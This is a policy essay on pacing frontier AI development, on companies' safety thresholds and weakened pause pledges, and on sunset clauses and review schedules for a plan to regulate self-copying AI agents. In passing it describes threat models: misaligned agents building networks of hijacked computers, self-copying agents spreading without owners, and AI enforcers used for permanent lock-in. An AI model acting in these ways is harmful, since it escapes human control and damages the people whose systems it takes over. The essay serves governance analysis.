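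On 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about the race, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he had not thought a slowdown made much sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to act coherently on their own or to reveal much about the danger. He changed his mind because AI was now helping to build its successors, and because of the July incident. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his estimate that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

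Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, one of the rivals who backed Amodei's call, promising to admit outside evaluators too.

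The two governments that mattered most, those of the United States and China, were hostile to a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that President Trump rejected one, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who thought the leading firms wanted to turn a short technical lead into lasting barriers. The article also cites Anthropic's purchases of computing power, which run to tens of billions of dollars a deal, as evidence that the company was not slowing down. Global Times has an obvious interest, but a pacing agreement among the leading firms could protect their lead. That would undermine the sample plan's assumption that early expansion gives no permanent advantage.

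### Anthropic reaches a threshold

On 10 November, shortly after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

A trigger that responds to expected progress is good design because it can go off before the danger arrives. But the same reading would have had different consequences a year earlier. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate or stop. Under the new one, it must do ambitious security research, keep complete records of its AI development for other AI systems to search for threats, test its models' behavior systematically, and produce risk reports that an outsider reviews. These measures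 could improve the next decision, but they don't slow development.

Anthropic did slow down a little. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or could check the new one. The article still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had told investors on 26 October about a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

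Anthropic disclosed the delay two weeks before it declared the threshold met, so the declaration can't have caused it. Managers could have chosen not to wait. The delay was also small compared with the acceleration. If a company progressing at twice its old rate stopped completely for six weeks every year, it would still progress at about 1.8 times the old rate, and Anthropic postponed only one stage of its work. Six weeks is between a ninth and a seventeenth of the extra time that Amodei said would help.

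### How many companies moved their thresholds

According to a caption in *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them as competition grew. The caption gives no source and seems to combine two different findings.

The figure of nine matches METR's count of companies with thresholds, out of twelve with published policies. METR does not claim that all nine later moved their thresholds. The phrase about goalposts resembles a comment by reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, who said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. All four are among METR's nine.

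The documents therefore support a count of four of nine, which may be too low because the institute did not grade Magic, G42, Microsoft or Amazon. The four mostly weakened the response they had promised, and Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that also changed a threshold. A better summary would be that, by mid-2026, half of the eight companies that had given conditions for halting development had weakened their pledge to pause. These four include the developers of several of the most capable models, so the result is bad even without the exaggeration.

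### Was this selection against restraint?

Critics argue that competition defeats a trigger just when the trigger matters. The Midas Project, which tracks changes to these policies, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that commitments seem to give way whenever they conflict with releasing a model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on limits for DNA research, with the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Commercial rivals rarely hold back, though scientific rivals may be able to.

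Selection, in the sense used for the delivery firms, also applies to AI developers. Suppose two developers have equal shares of the market, and the odds shift at a rate s of 1 a year towards whichever keeps developing. A developer that pauses alone for six weeks falls from 50% to 47% of the market. After a year it has 27%, and after two years 12%. A company could withstand a short pause alone, but if it paused alone for the year or two that Amodei thought would help, it would lose about half to three-quarters of its share.

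Restraint can also weaken without any company shrinking, because companies copy each other's policies. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that some frameworks let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Each company can defend this, since one more dangerous model adds little risk when another is already available. But if every company has such a clause, they can all lower their safeguards to match the least careful one.

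The record fits this account fairly well. Companies kept and spread filters, tests and reports, which cost little, and gave up the pause, which costs a lot. The record also fits a more innocent account, in which Anthropic found that it could not tell whether it had crossed its thresholds, and said so. Anthropic's success is some evidence against strong selection. It had the highest grade in the institute's index, and by Amodei's account it held its Mythos model back from February to June, giving up much of a several-month lead. It was still one of the two leading developers in September.

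Amodei even describes a selection pressure in the other direction. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in it. thezvi, who quotes this, agrees that it usually does good, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Recruitment can probably spread a practice when a good reputation roughly makes up for the burden, but it does not make up for the burden of a long pause.

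### Whether one company should bind itself

Anthropic's defence is that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. This holds only if its rivals are close behind and less careful, which each company can easily believe about the others. If every developer reasons this way, none stops, even if all would prefer to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the support it drew suggest that several developers may have been in that position.

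People who relied on the old pledge were angry instead because they had understood it to be binding. Karnofsky led the February rewrite. In the discussion of his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. The critic argues that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answers that he had always put his hopes in regulation, and that his 2024 report on if-then commitments had allowed for escape clauses in case a careless rival pulled ahead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises.

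Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's rewrite but later came to support it. They thought openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk. They still see a loss, because a company that actually paused would have sent a stronger signal than any report can.

Both sides come close to agreeing that a trigger has to bind everyone. Karnofsky writes that "we can't leave this up to the companies". Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must prove their models safe and whether the proof is good enough. Williams and Freund think the company should therefore push harder for regulation than it has. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further,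 with a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", while Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What the proposed remedies would change

A remedy can make a trigger more effective by giving people more time to act on a signal, or by holding rivals to the same rule so that acting carries no penalty.

| Remedy | Effect on the time available | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
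| Embedded evaluators | Shorten the time to confirm a signal | Companies that admit them, unless a law requires it |
| Mandatory testing and a 60- to 90-day wait | Guarantee a period in which to decide | Developers under the law's jurisdiction |
| White House Joint Commitment | Audits may find problems sooner, but no agreed sanction follows | Companies that signed |
| Limits on training chips | Slow to set up, but make a later pause easier to enforce | Anyone who needs new chips |

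Embedded evaluators would work inside an AI company, as bank supervisors do inside large banks, and check whether it follows the practices it describes. They could replace weeks of data requests with more continuous observation. A company can admit them without any agreement with its competitors, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI could promise to do so immediately. According to thezvi, the companies have only partly kept the promise, because they have trade secrets to protect and are not giving evaluators full employee-like access. Evaluators would shorten the confirmation stage, but they could not stop anything or change who makes the decision.

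In November, Amodei suggested that the law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build a more advanced one, along with risk assessments, independent testing and government power to block unsafe models. If a company would otherwise take six months from one generation to the next, a 90-day wait that overlapped with no other work would slow it by a third. If AI shortened that cycle to six weeks, the same wait would slow it by about two-thirds. The rule would therefore slow development proportionally more as it accelerated, without anyone having to measure the acceleration or agree that a threshold had been crossed.

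A waiting period also caps the number of generations. A 90-day wait allows about four a year and a 60-day wait about six, while Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would allow 26. Selection works through generations, so the cap directly limits how fast it can act among the leading models. It would not affect agents that copy themselves without a new round of training. Companies could also take bigger steps in each generation or keep using the previous model for research during the wait.

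A wait is useful only if somebody can use it to decide. Ninety days is enough for an authority that already has evaluators and the power to block a model, but much too short for a legislature that has to create both. A US law also would not bind Chinese developers, who would have to accept a similar rule by treaty. Amodei considers a speed limit on AI that improves itself one of the hardest international agreements to reach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, which is plausible while the American lead is long but much less so if it shrinks.

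The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and some leading companies released, is less demanding. Each company sets up internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the flexibility and notes that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break a public promise. It also asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", what the sanctions would be, and what would happen if a new company that never signed took the lead. The last question is serious for a plan meant to last a century, because a voluntary rule that burdens its signatories gives an advantage to companies that don't sign.

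Companies might bind each other by contract, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts treat agreements among competitors purely to restrict output as illegal without weighing their benefits. Holland & Knight warns that a joint promise to slow down could fall into that category, in which case a safety argument would probably not make it legal. A court would view joint investment in safety research very differently if each company set its own timetable. Existing exemptions for cooperative research give only partial protection.

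Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety. That is true of work with evaluators and of any delay a company chooses by itself. It is much more doubtful for limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research, which would bind rivals. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government mediation or waivers. A legislature could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the limits itself, because companies that obey a statute have not agreed among themselves to hold back. Either way, the law has to be settled before the signal comes, or negotiating the exemption will add to the lead time.

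Limits on chips would bind rivals without relying on their promises. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint, propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train leading models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. This is conceivable because only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company. Training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which is hard to hide. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more.

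They acknowledge that countries already hold large stocks of training chips, so a pause might fail without a thorough census. They also acknowledge that the companies whose models were approved could become monopolists, and that better training methods would make cheating easier over time. The sample plan has another gap, because a self-copying agent could spread on chips that only run models. However, it could not run an altered version of itself on chips with an approved model built into the circuits.

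This remedy also has the longest lead time. Old chips would have to wear out or leave service while manufacturers learned to make the new kind, so a government that waited for a trigger to start would see no quick effect. The census is the part it could begin now, with little burden on developers, and any later limit on training would depend on it.

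## Sunset clauses and reviews over a century

A trigger has no effect until a signpost reaches it. If planners chose the wrong signpost, or wrote a rule against a danger that never came, no reading will prompt anyone to reconsider the rule, and it stays in force. A sunset clause covers this case because the rule expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, whatever the signposts show. Later generations can then let a mistaken rule lapse instead of having to win a vote to repeal it.

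Temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if nobody acts, but that difference is large where laws are hard to pass. Gersen (2007) writes in *Temporary Legislation* that blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law. Elbridge Gerry similarly argued in the first US Congress that if a tax on imports had no end date, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

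### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that every law, including a constitution, should expire after nineteen years. He thought one generation had no right to bind another, because the earth belongs to the living. He based the term on the death rates of the time. Only a majority can bind a society, he reasoned, and more than half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead nineteen years later. Enforcing their laws after that was "an act of force and not of right".

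Jefferson also answered people who said that a later generation could always repeal what it disliked. In a passage reprinted in the Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025), he wrote that the people cannot assemble themselves and that their representatives are unreliable: "Factions get possession of the public councils. Bribery corrupts them."

Madison was sceptical because generations overlap, so no date separates one from the next, and because he expected lobbying and instability whenever an expiry date came near. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* also quotes his view that improvements made by the dead "form a charge against the living" who benefit from them. Gersen thinks Madison was clearly right that generations overlap but finds his argument about instability much less convincing. Madison did not object to temporary laws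 in themselves, since he proposed the end date on the import tax.

Jefferson's term depends on how fast the people under a law are replaced, and AI could change that rate in both directions. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that death has always limited how long values stay entrenched. If medicine or digital copying let people live indefinitely, the majority that made a law would never die, and Jefferson's argument would never release anyone from it. The AI systems under the law, meanwhile, are replaced very quickly, since a company that released a new model every six weeks would release about 165 in nineteen years.

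### How temporary laws have fared

Gersen's case for laws that expire is strongest when legislators are likely to make mistakes at first, as they may with a new danger that has just frightened the public. A temporary law lets them respond at once and leave the permanent decision until they know more and the fright has passed. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest with legislators they will need again in a few years.

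Temporary rules should also be easier to pass. Suppose a rule costs a company the same amount every year, and let δ be today's value of a dollar due next year. By Gersen's formula for the value of a law, a rule that lasts n years costs the company a fraction 1 − δ^n of what a permanent rule would. If δ is 0.95, a five-year rule costs 23% as much as a permanent one, and a twenty-year rule costs 64% as much. The company therefore has much less reason to fight a five-year licensing law, unless it expects the legislature to renew the law every time.

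Legislatures do let temporary laws lapse. Congress set the Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish malicious attacks on the government, to expire on 3 March 1801. Jefferson, whose supporters had been its targets, became president the next day, so the act was never used against the people who passed it. A federal ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. Other laws are renewed after serious debate, as most of the temporary parts of the PATRIOT Act were in 2006. Renewal can also become routine, as with the package of temporary tax provisions known as extenders, which Congress has kept extending since the late 1970s.

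The largest trial of regular expiry took place in the American states. From 1976 onwards, half of them passed sunset laws, most of which would close agencies unless legislators renewed them after a periodic review. The idea soon fell out of favour because agencies had to prepare their cases and committees had to hear them, while the benefits seemed small or uncertain. Gersen cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought the reviews had abolished only trivial rules that legislators would probably have repealed anyway. But a study of Tennessee found that legislators examined agencies more than before.

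In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen concedes that legislators may give a law little thought because it is temporary, and that companies may behave differently under a rule they expect to end. He raises the second problem in discussing the federal terrorism insurance act of 2002, which had a three-year term. If insurers treated the scheme as a stopgap, their behaviour was poor evidence for how to design a permanent one.

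An expiry date forces legislators to make a decision but doesn't provide the evidence they need to make it. In the sample plan, that evidence would have to come from regional trials without licences, which take two or three years and so must start well before the vote.

### Constitutions and treaties

Most constitutions have no sunset clause, but few last long. The University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007) describes a study of about 760 national constitutions since 1789, which lasted 16 years on average. The typical African constitution lasted about 10 years and the typical Latin American one 12.4. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) reports that only half last more than nineteen years, the lifespan Jefferson proposed, though the publisher's page for the book gives the figure as nine.

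If the risk of replacement were the same every year, a half-life of 19 years would mean that about 3% of constitutions lasted a century. Jones, a legal scholar at the University of Liverpool, counts 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America with a mean life of 43 years, which would let about 10% last that long. Both estimates are rough, because new constitutions fail more often than old ones. Still, most countries that adopted a century-long AI plan would probably replace their constitution before the plan ended. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, name wars, crises and ambitious executives among the main causes. A legislature may miss a renewal date during a war or a coup, so a rule that lapses by default could lapse at an especially bad time.

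The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. Article X required the parties to meet after 25 years and extend it, either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely and agreed to strengthen their five-yearly review conferences. The states without nuclear weapons gave up their best source of leverage over the states that had them, which had promised to work towards disarmament. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. A legislature could likewise remove the sunset clause from an AI law with one vote to renew the law indefinitely, so the law should also limit how long any single renewal can last.

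Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends a different precedent for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat to own and run a global satellite network. They needed an agreement quickly, so they signed interim terms and promised to negotiate lasting ones later. The interim terms gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5%, although fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of allies holding another 12.5%. Talks on lasting terms began in 1969. Under the resulting agreements, which took effect in 1973, the American share could not exceed 40%, and the American company that had managed the system lost that role.

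American negotiators had tried to keep the interim terms going for as long as possible, but they eventually conceded, partly because everyone had expected the American technological lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow. A growing lead would also weaken the allies' bargaining power at the second round of talks, when they would need it most. Interim terms for AI therefore depend on the sample plan's fourth assumption, that early expansion gives no permanent advantage. Forethought's later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, keeps Intelsat as its model and avoids locking in major decisions where possible.

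### When the reviewers have changed too

Suppose the government in the delivery example had allowed firms to drop their dispatchers as an experiment, with a review after fifteen years. By then 82% of firms have no dispatcher. These firms pay most of the trade association's fees and supply most of the witnesses. Most of the managers who would have defended dispatchers have left the business. Even an honest review would probably let firms continue without dispatchers, because the experiment has changed who takes part in the review.

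This goes beyond Jefferson's worry about bribery, since nobody has to corrupt anyone. It is Assadi's second route to an evolutionary future, and it could influence a review of AI rules if officials rely on AI systems to summarise the evidence.

We can't disqualify reviewers just because their values have changed. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, as the Dutch did about their rivers, and Jefferson would say that the living are entitled to decide. But a plan can make it harder for such reviewers to give away something that nobody can get back.

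Protections should continue by default, while permissions should lapse unless renewed. If a ban on publishing self-copying models has five-year terms, legislators must renew it 19 times for it to last a century. Even if each renewal has a 95% chance of passing, the chance that the ban never lapses is only about 38%, and nobody can recall a model published during a lapse. If the ban continues by default, its opponents have to pass a repeal in public. Permissions can safely expire by default because one that lapses by mistake can be granted again.

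Lawyers could disagree about which rules count as protections. For example, a law that let AI agents own themselves would protect the agents but also permit them to spread without human owners. One workable test is whether a later government could undo the consequences if the rule lapsed.

The choice of fallback matters as much as the expiry date. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal and finds that it depends on whether the underlying permanent policy is acceptable to certain key legislators, not on the temporary policy itself. If the stage B licences fell back to no rules, legislators who thought the licences badly designed might renew them anyway, whereas if the fallback were the registry, they could let the licences expire and write better ones.

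**Loosening needs a larger majority.** Suppose 20% of legislators want to lift the ban today, and the ratio of supporters to opponents of repeal grows exponentially at a rate s per year because existing pressures keep rewarding support for it. If s is 0.1, supporters reach half the seats in 14 years and two-thirds in 21. Requiring a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one therefore delays repeal by the time the ratio takes to double, which is ln 2/s. That is seven years if s is 0.1 but only 17 months if it is 0.5. Requiring two votes with an election between them would add a few years at any speed, so it is the better defence when opinion moves fast.

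A high threshold for repeal blocks a majority that has become wiser as well as one that has merely changed, so it will sometimes let a third of the legislature keep a bad rule in force. Such a threshold is justified only for the few rules that guard against irreversible steps.

**The founders leave a record of their reasons.** A useful record would set out what they feared, what they expected to happen with and without the rule, and what evidence would have changed their minds. It could include surveys of what people endorsed, with the exact questions. If the record for the licences predicted fast growth without them, and growth stayed at zero for ten years in a trial region that had none, that would count against the licences even for reviewers who had inherited the founders' fears. Records are easy to make and bind nobody, which is also their weakness. Reviewers whose values have changed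 will find the founders' reasons as unconvincing as we find old arguments for duelling, and if an AI system summarises the archive for them, they may not read the reasons at all.

### An enforcer that never changes

A reviewer that could not change would avoid these problems, and AI may make one possible. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes how. A dominant government would write a constitution, however complicated, and train an AGI to enforce it. The government would make police and military systems obey this AGI, so that nobody could build a rival force, and store copies of it in several places. As the working systems learned and changed, the government would reload the original AGI to check that they still served the constitution, much as if Americans could consult Madison and Hamilton about the meaning of theirs.

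Storage is the easy part. If ten copies each had an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the enforcers replaced lost copies annually, the chance of losing all ten in a given year would be one in 10^20. But the losses may not be independent, because a war or a shared software flaw could destroy all the copies together.

Sceptics can point out that every order in history has eventually collapsed or changed. Forethought replies that unpredictable change can still come to an end, as when a roulette ball settles in one slot. Past orders changed because rulers died, heirs had different values, new technology upset old arrangements and outsiders invaded, and advanced AI might remove all these causes.

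A better objection is that an AI enforcer may drift as it learns. If its goals were separate from its knowledge, an engineer could store the goals and let the rest change, but the two may be mixed together in systems trained the way today's are. Reloading the original would catch the drift, but an original from 2050 would not understand much of the world it had to judge in 2150, and learning about that world could make it drift again. Others expect an order without rivals to decay from within, since it would restrict innovation and face no competitor that did things better.

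Nobody has built anything like this, so the dispute rests on argument alone. I doubt planners need to settle it, because a rule can ruin a century-long plan without lasting for ever. An enforcer that nobody could remove for forty years would cancel two of the plan's general reviews.

A government may also be able to use a short period of control to secure a longer one, which William MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025). Suppose a government with AI police can make itself safe from removal for five years, and uses that time to learn how to stay safe for the next fifteen. If each year in power adds more than a year to the time it can expect to stay there, its rule never has to end. A sunset clause is useless against a government that has reached this point, so the first expiry dates on such powers matter far more than later ones.

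Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that every major new law or institution should need reauthorisation after, for example, twenty years, particularly where we don't yet have the wisdom to decide well, as with the rights of AI systems. For an AI enforcement system, a legal expiry date may not be enough, so engineers could also build one into the system. Its credentials for entering other people's networks would expire each year unless several named officials signed new ones, and the system would not help guard the signing process. An attacker could then disable enforcement by blocking the signatures, so cloud companies would need a way to carry out suspensions without the system.

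### Review dates for the sample plan

The sample plan has so far let every rule lapse unless the legislature renews it. The ban and the registry should now stay in force without renewal, though legislators must still vote on them at set dates. The time between votes on each part depends on how fast what it governs can change and how much damage a mistaken lapse would do.

| Part of the plan | Decision due | If nobody decides |
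|---|---|---|
| Estimates of s, the lead time and the tipping point | Every year, by regulators | Regulators plan for twice the last measured s |
| Authority of any AI enforcement system | Every year, by named officials | Lapses |
| Suspension of copying (stage C) | Every six months | Falls back to licences |
| Each agent's licence to copy itself | Every two years | Lapses |
| Licensing law and caps (stage B) | Every five years, or once the odds of the ownerless share have tripled | Falls back to the registry, unless the share is above its trigger point |
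| Registry and tracing (stage A) | Every ten years | Continues |
| Ban on publishing self-copying models | Every ten years | Continues; lifting it takes two-thirds in two votes, with an election between them |
| The plan as a whole | Every twenty years | Ban and registry continue; the rest lapses |

Five years suits the licensing law if the agents spread at a moderate speed. In the middle future, with licences in force, a share of 1% would grow to about 1.6% by the next review. In the fast future it would reach 17%, so a fixed date alone is not enough to time the review. The second condition, a tripling of the odds, takes eleven years at an s of 0.1 and 22 months at 0.6, so the review comes sooner when the agents spread faster. Forethought similarly suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation. Whoever measures the share could delay this early review by reporting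 low figures, but not beyond the fifth year.

The suspension needs the most frequent vote because it would do the most harm if it were a mistake. Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on American army funding on similar grounds, arguing that legislators would have to justify the army in a formal vote in front of their constituents. A short lapse in the suspension would be tolerable. If s is 2, a month under licences alone would raise the odds of the ownerless share by about 14%, compared with 4% under the suspension.

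If a trigger and a date conflict, as they did in the Iran agreement, the trigger prevails for the licences, so they cannot lapse while the share is above the trigger point or companies are withholding data. The date prevails for the suspension, because otherwise a government that controlled the measurements could prolong an emergency for as long as it liked.

The definition of an accountable owner should be subject to the same rule as the protections. Regulators could widen the set of agents that count as ownerless whenever agents found a way around the definition, but narrowing the set would require the same two votes as lifting the ban.

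Twenty years is close to Jefferson's term and also makes practical sense. At the first general review, many of the plan's writers will still be alive to explain it, and most adults will remember life before self-copying agents were common. By the third review, in year 60, few of the writers will be alive and few adults will remember that time. The first review is therefore the best time to correct the founders' mistakes, since later reviewers will have to rely more on records.

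The schedule is light compared with the state programmes that reviewed one agency after another. Even if the licensing law were in force from the start, the legislature would hold only about nine scheduled votes in the first twenty years. It should stagger the votes on the ban and the registry by five years, so that no single legislature decides both. But in the very fast future, the agents would pass the tipping point almost three years before the first scheduled vote.
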